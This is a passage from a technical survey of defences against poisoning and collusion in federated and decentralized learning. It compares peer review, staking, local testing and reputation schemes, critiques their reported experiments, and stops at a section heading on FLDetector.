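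DICE uses two hashes to stop lazy reviewers from copying other reviewers' results. Each reviewer publishes one hash of its result and another of the result combined with its own network address. A lazy reviewer can copy the first hash, but it can't compute the second without the full result, which includes the model's outputs on the test data. Reviewers reveal their full results only after the scheme has settled on a hash for each task. DICE also gives some reviewers unpredictable extra tasks to check that they did the work.

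The drawback is that the reviews don't use participants' private data. Instead, the party that wants the model has to supply test data, which makes this method a poor fit for a hospital federation. The method would not detect harm to the model's performance on H's rare disease unless the test data included that disease.

In TPFed, a scheme in which each participant chooses whom to learn from, participants publish hashes of their rankings of one another and reveal the rankings in the next round, so nobody can change a ranking after seeing the others. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that committing in advance doesn't stop reviewers who agree on their rankings beforehand. A group can still plan to rank its own members first.

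TPFed therefore uses the rankings mainly to find candidates. A participant then sends each candidate examples from a public dataset, receives the outputs of the candidate's model and measures their loss itself. The candidate's weight is

weight = s × exp(−γ × d) × exp(−λ × loss)

Here s is the share of rankings including the candidate that place it near the top. The distance d measures how much the two models differ, based on short codes that participants publish, and γ and λ are settings. If the outputs don't fit the published code, the weight is zero.

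Suppose an attacker gets a perfect s of 1 from its accomplices and an honest candidate gets 0.5. Their models are equally similar to the participant's, but the attacker's loss is 2.3 and the honest candidate's is 0.3. If λ = 2 and we leave out the similarity factor, which is the same for both, the honest candidate's weight is 0.27 and the attacker's is 0.01.

Li and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that collusion can affect only the choice of candidates, because s is also part of the final weight. An attacker whose answers were nearly as good as everyone else's would still benefit from accomplices' praise, and the accomplices could crowd honest participants out of the list of candidates. TPFed limits this crowding by choosing some candidates at random. In the experiments, malicious participants repeatedly reset their models to random parameters. TPFed's accuracy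 was largely unaffected when 20 or 40 per cent of participants did this, and it fluctuated moderately at 60 per cent. However, random models are easy to detect, and the experiments did not include groups that praised each other.

### Making honest behaviour pay

Another approach is to arrange rewards so that participants have no reason to lie. Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, call a protocol co-utile if it meets three conditions:

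- Nobody gains by deviating from it.
- Everyone is better off taking part than staying out.
- No other protocol would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

In one scheme, the server judges updates without knowing who made them. Each participant encrypts its update for the server and passes it to another participant, who either submits it to the server or passes it on. The maker and first forwarder of a good update each gain half a unit of reputation, while the maker of a bad update loses a full unit.

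Forwarders have reasons to follow the rules. They don't know whether they are first in the chain, so they may earn a reward. They also keep the signed message they received, because it proves that a bad update came from someone else. The scheme derives each participant's record keepers, usually three or more, from a hash of the participant's pseudonym, so nobody can choose friendly ones. If the dishonest record keepers don't coordinate, two honest ones are enough, because their matching figures will be the most common.

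Anonymity also prevents bad-mouthing, because the server can't aim a false verdict at a particular participant. A peer evaluation scheme could likewise hide each update's sender from the reviewers. This would help against bad-mouthing but not against mutual praise, because accomplices can tell each other what they sent.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 participants over 500 rounds. Ninety always sent good updates, and the other ten did so only 20 per cent of the time. The correlation between participants' final reputations and their share of good updates was 0.998. The simulation varied the quality of the updates but not the honesty of the record keepers. The argument for good behaviour also depends on the server being able to recognise bad updates.

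It also assumes that most participants want a good model. A hospital that would gain more from harming a rival than from a better model counts as malicious, and the rewards may not influence it.

### Money at stake

Blockchain-based schemes often require reviewers to put down a deposit, called a stake, which they lose if they cheat. In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), randomly chosen participants test the merged model on their own data. Each votes to accept the model unless its score has fallen by more than 5 per cent since the previous round. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winning side.

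They argue that lying doesn't pay. Let r be the malicious share of the voters, all of whom vote dishonestly. If r is below one half, each liar loses its stake. If r is above one half, each liar gains (1 − r)/r times the stake. Averaged over all values of r from 0 to 1, the result is

−0.5 + (ln 2 − 0.5) = −0.31

so a liar loses 31 per cent of a stake per vote on average. But this average treats every value of r as equally likely, whereas a colluding group may have a good idea of its own size. If it makes up 60 per cent of the voters, each member gains two thirds of a stake every time.

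In a simulation with 50 participants who started with 64 tokens each, dishonest voters lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds. Dong and colleagues then assumed that nobody would vote dishonestly, so the malicious participants in their main experiments sent harmful updates but voted honestly. The good accuracy in those experiments therefore doesn't measure how well the method works when reviews are dishonest.

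Stakes also penalize honest reviewers who disagree with the majority. If each vote requires a stake of 8 tokens, H would lose all 64 of its tokens after eight votes against the majority, and the scheme would permanently remove it.

A fairer scheme would take a reviewer's stake only when there is proof that the reviewer lied. *DICE* comes closer because honest reviewers get identical results, although a committee vote still settles conflicts. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) takes part of the stake of anyone who disputes a valid block, which discourages bad-mouthing but not false praise. Both schemes give more influence to reviewers with larger stakes, as does Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. A wealthy attacker can therefore buy influence without having useful data.

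### When the majority is captured

Many schemes give more weight to reviewers who have agreed with the majority before. This works while the majority is honest, but if dishonest reviewers temporarily become the majority, they gain weight and are then hard to outvote.

Suppose that ten reviewers start with a weight of 1 each and four of them collude. The scheme halves the weight of everyone on the losing side. In one round, three honest reviewers are offline, and the four colluders outvote the other three. The same thing happens in the next round, so those three now have a weight of 0.25 each. When all ten reviewers are back, the honest ones have a total weight of

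3 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.75

against the colluders' 4. Four liars now outvote six honest reviewers, and every further vote widens the gap. The reviewers' records would show the honest ones as unreliable. Forfeited stakes have the same effect, because the losing side runs out of tokens.

PoCQ bases a reviewer's reputation on whether others accept its updates, not on whether it votes with the majority. This avoids punishing honest dissent directly, but a participant who trains honestly and lies in its reviews keeps a good reputation until someone proves the lie. PoCQ also still depends on an honest majority. When eight of the 20 participants reversed their updates, its accuracy was still 77.6 per cent, but with ten, accuracy collapsed, as described earlier. Recomputing the votes would not have exposed the attack, because the reviewers had correctly compared the updates with a median that the attackers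 controlled.

The number of attackers mattered less when their updates did not push the model in the same direction. When 11 of the 20 participants added independent random noise, PoCQ still rejected almost all of their updates, and accuracy was 73.1 per cent.

To avoid relying on the majority to judge itself, a scheme needs evidence that the majority cannot change. Abed and colleagues mention a trusted dataset like the one in FLTrust. Participants can also test updates themselves before using them, as in TPFed. Dishonest reviewers cannot change the results of those tests, even if they control the vote.

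## Filtering when each participant judges its own neighbours

In a network without a server, each participant can test the updates it receives and act on the results alone. There is no single shared model. In each round, a participant:

1. trains its own model on its own data,
2. sends the model to its neighbours, the participants it has a direct connection to,
3. tests the models it receives on private examples that it didn't use for training,
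4. discards those that fail and merges the rest into its own model.

Participants usually send whole models instead of changes, because they no longer start the round from the same parameters.

This leaves no vote for liars to rig, but each participant has to recognise attackers with nothing but its own data.

### Early schemes: Bristle and Sentinel

In *BRISTLE* (Verbraeken, 2021), all participants start from the same pretrained model and train only its last layer, in which each class has its own parameters. A participant can therefore take over what a neighbour has learned about one class and ignore the rest. It first sorts the models it receives into three equal groups by their distance from its own, then selects at most 30 to test, by default 36 per cent from the nearest group, 48 per cent from the middle one and 16 per cent from the farthest. It tests these models on every class for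 which it has at least ten test examples, and merges a neighbour's parameters for a class only if the neighbour's model does at least as well on that class as the participant's own.

If a participant has no examples of a class, it estimates the weight from the model's results on the other classes. This lets it learn new classes, but Verbraeken acknowledges that a malicious model that does well on familiar classes can then do damage on unfamiliar ones.

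In the main non-IID tests, each of ten participants had examples of only four of the ten handwritten digits. Mozi, an older method that tests whole models on local data, withstood attackers who mislabelled their examples, but its participants never learned to recognise digits missing from their own data. Bristle reached 2.3 times the accuracy of the most resilient alternatives. Bristle and the alternatives all had a favourable starting point, because they used the same model pretrained on handwritten letters, which look much like digits.

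Baltensperger (2023), in *A Secure Aggregation Protocol for Decentralized Federated Learning*, introduced Sentinel, which tests whole models but averages the results over rounds. A participant discards models whose cosine similarity to its own is too low and measures the loss of the others on a few hundred private examples. Each model then gets the weight

weight = exp(−(neighbour's average loss − own average loss) / own average loss)

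A neighbour's model with a lower loss than the participant's own gets a weight of 1, and very small weights become zero. The filter becomes stricter as the participant's model improves. If a neighbour's average loss is 0.25 higher than the participant's, the neighbour's weight is 0.61 when the participant's loss is 0.5, but only 0.08 once that loss has fallen to 0.1. Finally, the participant scales down any layers with a larger norm than its own. Baltensperger concludes that better defences are still needed against backdoors, as one would expect of a test based on loss.

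### LIGHTYEAR: keeping models that behave alike

Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Don't Reach for the Stars*, present LIGHTYEAR, which selects models by how closely they behave like the participant's own. The participant runs each received model on its validation examples and calculates three terms:

- **Accuracy agreement** measures whether the two models get the same examples right.
- **Calibration agreement** is one minus the difference between the models' calibration errors. A calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy.
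- **Sharpness agreement** is one minus the average difference between the entropies of their predictions. Entropy is zero when a model is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability.

The score is the average of the three. The participant accepts a model if the score reaches a threshold, and moves its own model towards the average of the accepted ones:

new model = old model + 0.95^t × (average of accepted models − old model)

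Here t is the round number. The participant moves 95 per cent of the way in round 1 and 54 per cent in round 12, and this decrease makes training steadier when participants' data differs.

The paper's formula for accuracy agreement seems to contain a misprint, because an exact copy of the participant's own model would score 0.67 and fail the threshold of 0.75. By analogy with the other terms, it should probably be one minus the share of examples that only one of the two models gets right. Suppose this share is 10 per cent, the calibration errors differ by 0.03 and the entropies by 0.20. The score is then

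(0.90 + 0.97 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.89

and the participant accepts the model. A model with random parameters might spread its probability evenly over 62 characters, which gives an entropy of 4.1. If the participant's own model has an average entropy of 0.5, the sharpness term is −2.6, and the total is negative whatever the other terms are.

Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay tested LIGHTYEAR with eight participants on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, and with five on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. The Camelyon17 models decide whether an image shows a tumour, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. In both tests, every participant exchanged models with all the others for 12 rounds. The threshold was 0.75 on FEMNIST and 0.6 on Camelyon17. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when the malicious participants reversed the sign of their parameters. BALANCE, another method for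 networks without a server, filters models by their distance from the participant's own.

| Method | FEMNIST, 1 of 8 malicious | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | Camelyon17, 1 of 5 malicious | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Krum | 71.4 | 71.4 | 15.5 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| BALANCE | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.2 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| LIGHTYEAR | 90.1 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 81.2 | 94.2 |

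LIGHTYEAR was about as accurate when attackers sent random parameters, added noise, or switched between attacks from round to round. Like Zeno's loss test, it doesn't need an honest majority.

The results also suggest that cooperation helped very little. When seven of the eight participants are malicious, the only honest one receives nothing useful, so 88.5 per cent is probably close to what a participant achieves by training alone. Having six honest neighbours instead of none added less than two percentage points.

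On Camelyon17, LIGHTYEAR did best when four of the five hospitals were malicious, probably because merging with other honest hospitals did more harm than good. Two of the hospitals produce their images differently from the other three, and the lower threshold may have let in honest models that didn't suit the recipient. With one to three attackers, the standard deviation of the accuracies was 15 to 19 percentage points, so some hospitals probably did much worse than the average. All the attacks were crude, and none used backdoors or updates crafted to look honest.

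### FedSharp: screening, ranking and averaging

Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, study wireless networks in which transmission adds random noise to every model. The participants form a ring and take turns. Each one stores the latest models from its predecessors in the ring, and the number of predecessors is twice the assumed maximum number of attackers. In the experiments, 33 of 100 participants were malicious, so each participant stored 66 models, at least 33 of them honest. On its turn, a participant does the following:

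1. It calculates the coordinate-wise median of the stored models and each model's deviation from it. It discards models whose deviation is concentrated in very few parameters.
2. It measures the loss of the remaining models on 80 of its own examples and keeps the 33 with the lowest loss.
3. It averages these 33 models. If their noise is independent, this divides the variance of the noise by 33.
4. It trains the average on its own data for five steps. One penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise, and another keeps it close to the average, so that it doesn't drift towards the participant's own classes.
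5. It sends the result to the next 66 participants.

The first step targets what Sinha and colleagues call a hidden attack, in which the malicious model matches the average honest model except for a large change to one parameter. A loss test tends to favour such a model, because averaging has removed most of the noise that the honest models still carry. FedSharp therefore calculates

peak ratio = √d × (largest deviation in any parameter) / (length of the whole deviation)

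where d is the number of parameters. The model for handwritten digits has about 90,000. Ordinary noise gives a ratio of about 4.8, a deviation in a single parameter can give up to 300, and FedSharp rejects anything above 11.9.

Sinha and colleagues compared FedSharp with Basil, an earlier ring method in which a participant tests the models of ten predecessors and continues with the one with the lowest loss. The attackers either sent random models or used the hidden attack. On handwritten digits, FedSharp reached 93.5 to 94.9 per cent accuracy and Basil reached 29.4 to 38.1 per cent. On CIFAR-10, FedSharp reached 32.8 to 48.8 per cent and Basil reached 10.0 to 30.5 per cent.

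Most of this gap comes from noise, not attackers. Basil rejected all the random models, and its accuracy collapsed similarly when nobody was malicious. On handwritten digits, Basil did about as well without noise as FedSharp did with noise. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that averaging many models helps on noisy connections than that FedSharp detects attackers better. The hidden attack is an exception. FedSharp's screening reduced the malicious share of the merged digit models to about 2 per cent, and on IID data even the worst-off honest participant reached 94.7 per cent accuracy.

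Each result comes from a single run. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data under the hidden attack, FedSharp reached 33.0 per cent and a version of Basil with some data sharing reached 31.6. Sinha and colleagues consider this difference too small to establish an improvement. FedSharp also needs a reliable upper limit on the number of attackers, and each participant must send its model to two thirds of the network.

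### Learning how much to trust each neighbour

LIGHTYEAR gives its three terms equal weight. In *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning* (Lanier, Ge and colleagues, 2026), each participant instead learns from its own data which signals matter. Participants exchange predictions rather than models, so a small device can learn from a neighbour with a larger model of a different design.

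Each participant first trains alone. It then sends held-out images to its neighbours, compares their predictions with its private labels and calculates six numbers for each neighbour:

- the neighbour's average accuracy over all classes,
- its accuracy weighted by how common each class is in the participant's own data,
- the overlap between the two participants' class distributions,
- a second measure of the difference between those distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence,
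- how evenly the neighbour's predictions spread over the classes,
- how many connections the neighbour has.

A small neural network turns these numbers into weights that add up to one. The participant trains this network so that the weighted average of all predictions, including its own, best fits the held-out labels. It then uses the network to weight its neighbours, both when it learns from their predictions and when it combines predictions in actual use. If the neighbours together are less accurate than the participant's own model, their influence on training is multiplied by the ratio of the two accuracies. For example, if the neighbours' accuracy is 0.60 and the participant's is 0.80, their influence falls to three quarters of its full value.

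Lanier and colleagues tested this on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 50 participants who had about four neighbours each. Accuracy was 86.5 per cent, compared with 79.1 for training alone and 79.5 for the best alternative that also exchanges only predictions. Weights based only on accuracy in each class reached 84.9 per cent, so the other signals added less than two points, about one standard deviation of the results. Fitting a separate weight for each neighbour directly to the held-out labels reached only 81.2 per cent, probably because these weights overfit the small sample.

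These experiments included no attackers, and Lanier and colleagues leave robustness to future work. A malicious neighbour that recognised the test images could give correct predictions for them and false ones later. Participants also have to send images to their neighbours, which many hospitals couldn't do.

### Participants with too many malicious neighbours

Even when most participants are honest, some can end up with mostly malicious neighbours. Take a network of 1,000 participants, 200 of them malicious, in which everyone has ten random neighbours. By the same binomial calculation as for review panels, at least five of the ten neighbours are malicious for 3.3 per cent of honest participants, or about 26 of the 800. More neighbours reduce the number quickly:

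| Neighbours per participant | Chance that at least half are malicious | Honest participants affected, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 46 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 26 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 2 |
| 30 | 0.02% | Usually none |

A server can draw new reviewers in every round, but in a fixed network the same 26 participants keep these neighbours throughout training. The problem barely shows in average accuracy. If the accuracy of these 26 fell from 90 to 10 per cent, the average over all 800 participants would fall by only 2.6 percentage points.

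The harm malicious neighbours can do depends on the filter. In LIGHTYEAR and Sentinel, a participant checks each model it receives against its own, so it can reject all its malicious neighbours and, at worst, train alone. Filters that compare the received models with each other are more vulnerable. FedSharp's median is unreliable if most of the stored models are malicious, and ARGUS, the trigger search described earlier, needs an honest neighbour to confirm a suspicion.

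Training almost alone also reduces accuracy when a participant's data is narrow. Verbraeken tested Bristle with 100 honest participants and 100 attackers. When honest participants were linked to only 2 per cent of the other honest participants, no method reached satisfactory accuracy. At 5 per cent, Bristle and Krum did quite well, though they needed many more rounds than in a fully connected network.

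The calculation assumes that attackers cannot choose their neighbours. If they can, 200 attackers with ten connections each have 2,000 connections, enough to make up half the neighbours of 400 honest participants.

### Drawing new neighbours every round

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) introduces RPEL, a method that changes each participant's neighbours every round so that no participant is permanently exposed to the same attackers. Each participant asks a few randomly chosen others for their models and merges them with its own by robust aggregation. Because the participant chooses whom to ask, attackers cannot flood it with models. RPEL doesn't test models on private data, though a participant could add such a test.

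With ten new neighbours per round, about 3.3 per cent of honest participants still get at least five malicious ones, but the affected participants change each round. Over 100 rounds, 96 per cent of honest participants have at least one such round, and the average honest participant has about three. As with a bad review panel, honest models in the next round can repair the damage.

RPEL's guarantee doesn't rely on this recovery. It requires malicious models to be a minority in every merge by every honest participant. The participant's own model counts, so with ten neighbours the requirement fails when six or more are malicious. In the network of 1,000, that would happen in about 500 of the 80,000 merges over 100 rounds. With 60 neighbours, the chance of it happening even once is below 1 per cent.

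The number of neighbours each participant needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants and rounds. In a simulation by El Mrini and colleagues with 100,000 participants, 10,000 of them malicious, drawing 30 neighbours was enough to keep an honest majority in every merge for 200 rounds. They note that existing guarantees for fixed networks require the honest participants to stay connected through paths that avoid attackers. Ensuring this for any placement of 200 attackers takes about 400 connections per participant.

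The guarantee allows attackers to know everything, send different models to different participants and even change identities between rounds. But it depends on several conditions:

- Every participant can reach every other one and draws its neighbours uniformly at random.
- Fewer than half of all participants are malicious, and the designer knows a limit on their number. Sybil identities could break this condition.
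- Everyone works in step and answers promptly. Otherwise attackers could slow down training by delaying their replies.
- The differences between honest participants' data are limited. Even then, non-IID data leaves an error that more rounds don't remove.
- Each merge contains enough honest models. The proof requires κ + 1/h < 1/6, where h is the guaranteed number of honest models and κ measures the error of the robust rule.

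El Mrini and colleagues tested RPEL on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants, three of them malicious. With six neighbours per round, accuracy was close to 75 per cent, about the same as when each participant contacted all 19 others. Here h was 4, so 1/h alone exceeds one sixth and the guarantee doesn't apply. The result is therefore empirical and doesn't confirm the theory. In tests on handwritten digits, RPEL also did better than methods on fixed random networks with the same number of connections. The advantage was clearest for the worst-performing honest participant and when there were few connections.

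### What participants lose without a common verdict

Local tests favour models that resemble the participant's own. Hospital H, the only one that treats a rare disease, would again look slightly harmful to the other nine. If they all reject its model, H can still diagnose the disease, but a patient who goes to another hospital gets the wrong diagnosis. The Mozi participants, who recognised only the digits in their own data, had the same problem. LIGHTYEAR might even reject a better model because it corrects many of the participant's mistakes, which makes the two models agree less. Sentinel avoids this by lowering a neighbour's weight only when the neighbour's loss is higher.

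Favouring a few neighbours can still benefit an individual participant. In one example from Lanier and colleagues, a participant with seven neighbours gave most of the weight to two well-connected ones with larger models and almost none to four others. Its accuracy was 89.9 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for its own model alone. But if many participants rely on the same two neighbours, an attacker who takes over either one can harm all of those participants.

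Selective merging can also split a network into groups. Suppose two groups of hospitals use different scanners, and models from different groups have an agreement score of 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, all the hospitals merge their models at first. If local training then lowers the score to 0.74, each group merges only its own models. Models within each group become more alike while the two groups drift further apart, and nothing in the rule brings them back together. The five hospitals in the LIGHTYEAR experiment might have split this way, but Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay don't report which hospitals accepted each other's models.

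Finally, an attacker that one participant rejects stays active everywhere else. Suppose an attacker has ten honest neighbours, each of whom independently detects its model 90 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them accepts it in a given round is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

That neighbour then passes on a merged model that contains some of the harm, and its own neighbours see only that it came from an honest sender. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect on IID CIFAR-10 data under the hidden attack, where FedSharp outperformed even a noise-free Basil. They attribute this to FedSharp's screening, which removes changes that honest models would otherwise inherit from malicious ones.

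Participants could limit the spread by warning each other about attackers, but then a false warning could turn them against an honest participant.

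## Keeping a record across rounds and deciding whom to exclude

One bad review is weak evidence against a participant, because honest participants have bad rounds too. A record covering many rounds can distinguish bad luck from repeated harm and reveal harm too small to detect in any single round.

### Small biases that add up

Suppose that a model has one parameter and that honest updates vary with a standard deviation of 1, because each participant trains on a small random sample. A fifth of the participants are malicious, and their updates are on average 0.5 lower than the honest ones. No single update looks unusual. But training comes to rest where the merged updates average zero, and at that point the honest participants still propose an average change of +0.1:

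0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0

The model stays there however long training continues.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule that ignores who sent which update can guarantee avoiding a lasting error of this kind. For example, 100 participants could be in either of two situations. In the first, all of them are honest, and in each round each has a 1 in 10 chance of sending 10 and otherwise sends 0, so the correct average is 1. In the second, 90 honest participants always send 0 and ten attackers always send 10, so the correct average is 0. Either way, the server receives about ninety 0s and ten 10s per round, so a rule that ignores the senders treats both situations alike and gets at least one of them wrong. A server that keeps records can soon tell them apart, because in the first situation a given participant has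 only a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending 10 three times in a row.

The proof covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The remaining error grows with the share of malicious contributors and the variance of the honest updates.

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its updates instead of the latest one:

m(t) = (1 − β) × latest update + β × m(t − 1)

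With β = 0.99, the standard deviation among honest participants in the first example shrinks from 1 to 0.07, while the attackers' bias stays at 0.5. The bias is now seven standard deviations, large enough for a robust rule to limit its effect. With β = 0.9, it would be only about two. An attacker can still send any update, but to avoid standing out it has to stay near the honest updates, which now lie close together.

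In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, five of them malicious (11 in one attack), momentum generally improved every robust rule. Centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy reached without an attacker, even against two attacks that rely on small biases. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later showed that redesigned versions of these attacks can evade centred clipping.

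The theory also assumes that all participants draw their data from the same source. If they don't, averaging over time removes only the random part of their differences. Hospital H, the only one that treats a rare disease, differs from the others in the same direction in every round, so momentum would make it stand out as clearly as an attacker.

### A running reputation

Momentum limits what attackers can do but doesn't identify them. For that, a scheme can give each participant a reputation and update it after every round:

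new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × verdict

The verdict is +1 for a good round and −1 for a bad one. The decay λ is the share of the old reputation that carries over. A participant with a reputation of 1 falls to 2λ^k − 1 after k consecutive bad rounds.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rounds until a reputation of 1 falls below 0 | 7 | 69 |
| Good rounds until a reputation of −1 rises above 0 | 7 | 69 |
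| Long-run range if every fifth round is bad | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Share of rounds below 0.5 for an honest participant with random false verdicts in 20 per cent of rounds | about 27% | about 4% |

A short memory reacts quickly but produces more false alarms. With a long memory (λ = 0.99), a trusted participant could attack for 68 rounds before its reputation became negative, which is long enough to plant a backdoor. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that attackers may behave well to gain trust and attack later. A good reputation therefore shouldn't exempt anyone from the tests in the current round.

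The last two rows show a second problem, which is that an attacker can keep a better record than an honest participant. With λ = 0.9, an attacker that misbehaves every fifth round never falls below a threshold of 0.5. An honest participant that gets as many bad verdicts, but at random, has the same average reputation of 0.6. It still falls below the threshold in about a quarter of all rounds, because its bad verdicts sometimes come close together.

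A record also averages out only random errors. If the reviewers wrongly fault hospital H in every round, its reputation falls to −1, and the long record makes their mistake look well supported.

### Catching occasional misbehaviour

One remedy is to make reputation easier to lose than to regain. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, add 0.05 after good behaviour and subtract 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, within limits of 0 and 1. Under this rule, a reputation falls in the long run only if the share of bad rounds exceeds

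0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 25%

A participant that misbehaves every fifth round gains 0.20 and loses 0.15 in each five-round cycle, so its reputation rises to 1 and then moves between 0.85 and 1. To catch a participant that misbehaves every tenth round, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain. Honest participants wrongly flagged in more than a tenth of their rounds would then lose their reputation too.

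*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) multiplies reputations instead of adding to them. If the error jumps after a round, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by a penalty below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies their reputations by a factor slightly above 1, capping each reputation at 1. Attackers are in bad rounds repeatedly, while honest participants are in them only by chance. But with a penalty of 0.5 and a recovery factor of 1.1, for example, a single bad round halves an honest participant's reputation, which then takes eight good rounds to recover. The server also weights its selection of participants by reputation, so those with a low reputation get fewer opportunities to recover.

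A scheme can also count serious offences separately, so that good rounds don't erase them. If three offences lead to suspension, the participant that misbehaves every fifth round is suspended in round 15. However, if offences never expire, the scheme will eventually suspend honest participants too. If reviewers wrongly report a serious offence in 1 per cent of rounds, 88 per cent of honest participants will have at least three offences after 500 rounds. If only the last 50 rounds count, 1.4 per cent will have that many at any one time. An attacker can still avoid suspension by striking only once every 25 rounds, but its attacks are then much rarer.

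Random rechecks help when a scheme tests trusted participants less often to save work. Suppose the scheme gives each participant a thorough test in a randomly chosen fifth of the rounds, and the test detects an attack 90 per cent of the time. Each attack then has an 18 per cent chance of detection. A participant that attacks every fifth round gets through 100 rounds undetected with a probability of

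(1 − 0.18)^20 = 1.9%

Rechecks have to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew the schedule could behave well whenever a test was due. Even when it can't predict the tests, this attacker submits about five harmful updates on average before being caught. Rechecks are therefore better suited to damage that later rounds can repair than to backdoors.

### FLARE: three signals and a moving threshold

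In FLARE, the server calculates each participant's reputation from three signals:

- **Consistency** is a running average of the cosine between the participant's update and the average of its own earlier updates.
- **Anomaly** compares the update with the others in the round. The distance d from their average takes into account how much each parameter normally varies. The score is 1 up to a distance of 2.5 and exp(−0.5 × (d − 2.5)) beyond it, so a distance of 4.5 gives 0.37.
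- **Temporal behaviour** combines how often the participant takes part with how regular its response times are.

The server gives more weight to signals that currently separate trusted from suspicious participants. None of the three signals uses test data, but a peer evaluation scheme could add its reviewers' verdicts as a fourth.

The threshold for full trust changes from round to round:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × share of suspicious participants

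Convergence measures how stable the model has become. If convergence is 0.5 and a fifth of the participants look suspicious, the threshold is 0.60. A participant scoring 0.60 or above gets full weight. One scoring between 0.30 and 0.60 gets a reduced weight, so a score of 0.45 gives a weight of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The server excludes anyone scoring below 0.30.

Younesi and colleagues lower the threshold when many participants look suspicious so that the server doesn't exclude too many at once. This could backfire if some members of a malicious group send obviously bad updates, because that would make it easier for the rest to stay in.

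The experiments used 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, with non-IID data. SVHN contains photos of house numbers.

| Attack | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 91.7% | 87.5% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 90.6% | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9% | 89.4% | 85.5% |
| Attacking 30 per cent of the time | 92.5% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| Imitating honest updates, with a small steady drift | 82.6% | 71.5% | 51.1% |
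| Harmful updates within the normal spread (ALIE) | 86.3% | 29.3% | 22.6% |

*Final accuracy of the model with FLARE.*

FLARE largely failed against ALIE on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. ALIE's updates resemble honest ones on all three signals, and a record can only accumulate evidence that the signals pick up. The paper also reports F1 scores as a measure of detection quality, but these are high even in runs with no attacker to detect, so the accuracies are easier to interpret.

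The intermittent attackers in this test misbehaved 30 per cent of the time, just above the 25 per cent at which the reputation points added and subtracted cancel out. The good result is therefore little evidence of how the method handles attackers who misbehave less often. It is also unclear how much these points matter, because the published algorithm recalculates a participant's reputation from the three signals whenever that participant trains.

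Reducing weights seems to have helped. When Younesi and colleagues switched off the reduction, accuracy under the intermittent attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.0 to 76.1 per cent. It fell to 80.2 per cent when they switched off reputation decay.

### RepuNet: reputation without a server

*RepuNet* (Marroqui Penalva, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2025) is a system for networks in which each participant keeps its own record of its neighbours. The participant scores each neighbour from 0 to 1 on four things: how similar the neighbour's model is to its own, how many parameters have changed compared with earlier rounds, how late the model arrives and how many messages the neighbour sends. The last two detect participants who slow down training by delaying their models or flooding the network. Each neighbour starts with a reputation of 0.6. The participant normally rejects models from any neighbour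 whose reputation is below 0.6 and weights the others by reputation.

RepuNet gives more weight to signals that depart most from their past values. In one example, a neighbour began sending poisoned models in round 7. In round 8, it scored 0.36 for similarity and 0.29 for changed parameters, but 0.94 for punctuality and 0.87 for messages. Equal weights would have given it an overall score of 0.62, enough to pass. RepuNet gave the first two signals 82 per cent of the weight, which lowered the score to 0.43. It then combined this score with the neighbour's earlier reputation.

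Participants can also combine their own rating of a neighbour with the average of other participants' ratings. A participant who sends falsely low ratings has more influence on an average than on a median. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues argue that these ratings are trustworthy because only participants running the reputation module can send them, but a participant can run the module and still send false ratings.

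The table shows F1 scores, which here measure how well the model classifies images of handwritten digits. Except where stated, 30 per cent of contributors were malicious.

| Poisoning | With RepuNet, round 8 | Without RepuNet, round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Every round from round 7 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| As above, with 60 per cent malicious | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Every round from round 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Every second round | 0.68 | 0.68 |
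| Every third round | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The two columns come from different rounds. The models without RepuNet had been under attack for three rounds longer, so the table probably overstates the benefit. The paper's abstract reports F1 scores above 95 per cent for these digits, but none of its poisoning results reach that level.

RepuNet brought no clear benefit when the attackers poisoned only every second or third round. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues suggest giving the system a longer memory, since attackers also regained some reputation between bursts in the delay and flooding tests. But intermittent poisoning may have done little damage in the first place, since the model with no defence scored as high under it as the best defended model did under constant poisoning.

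### FLDetector: comparing participants with their own past

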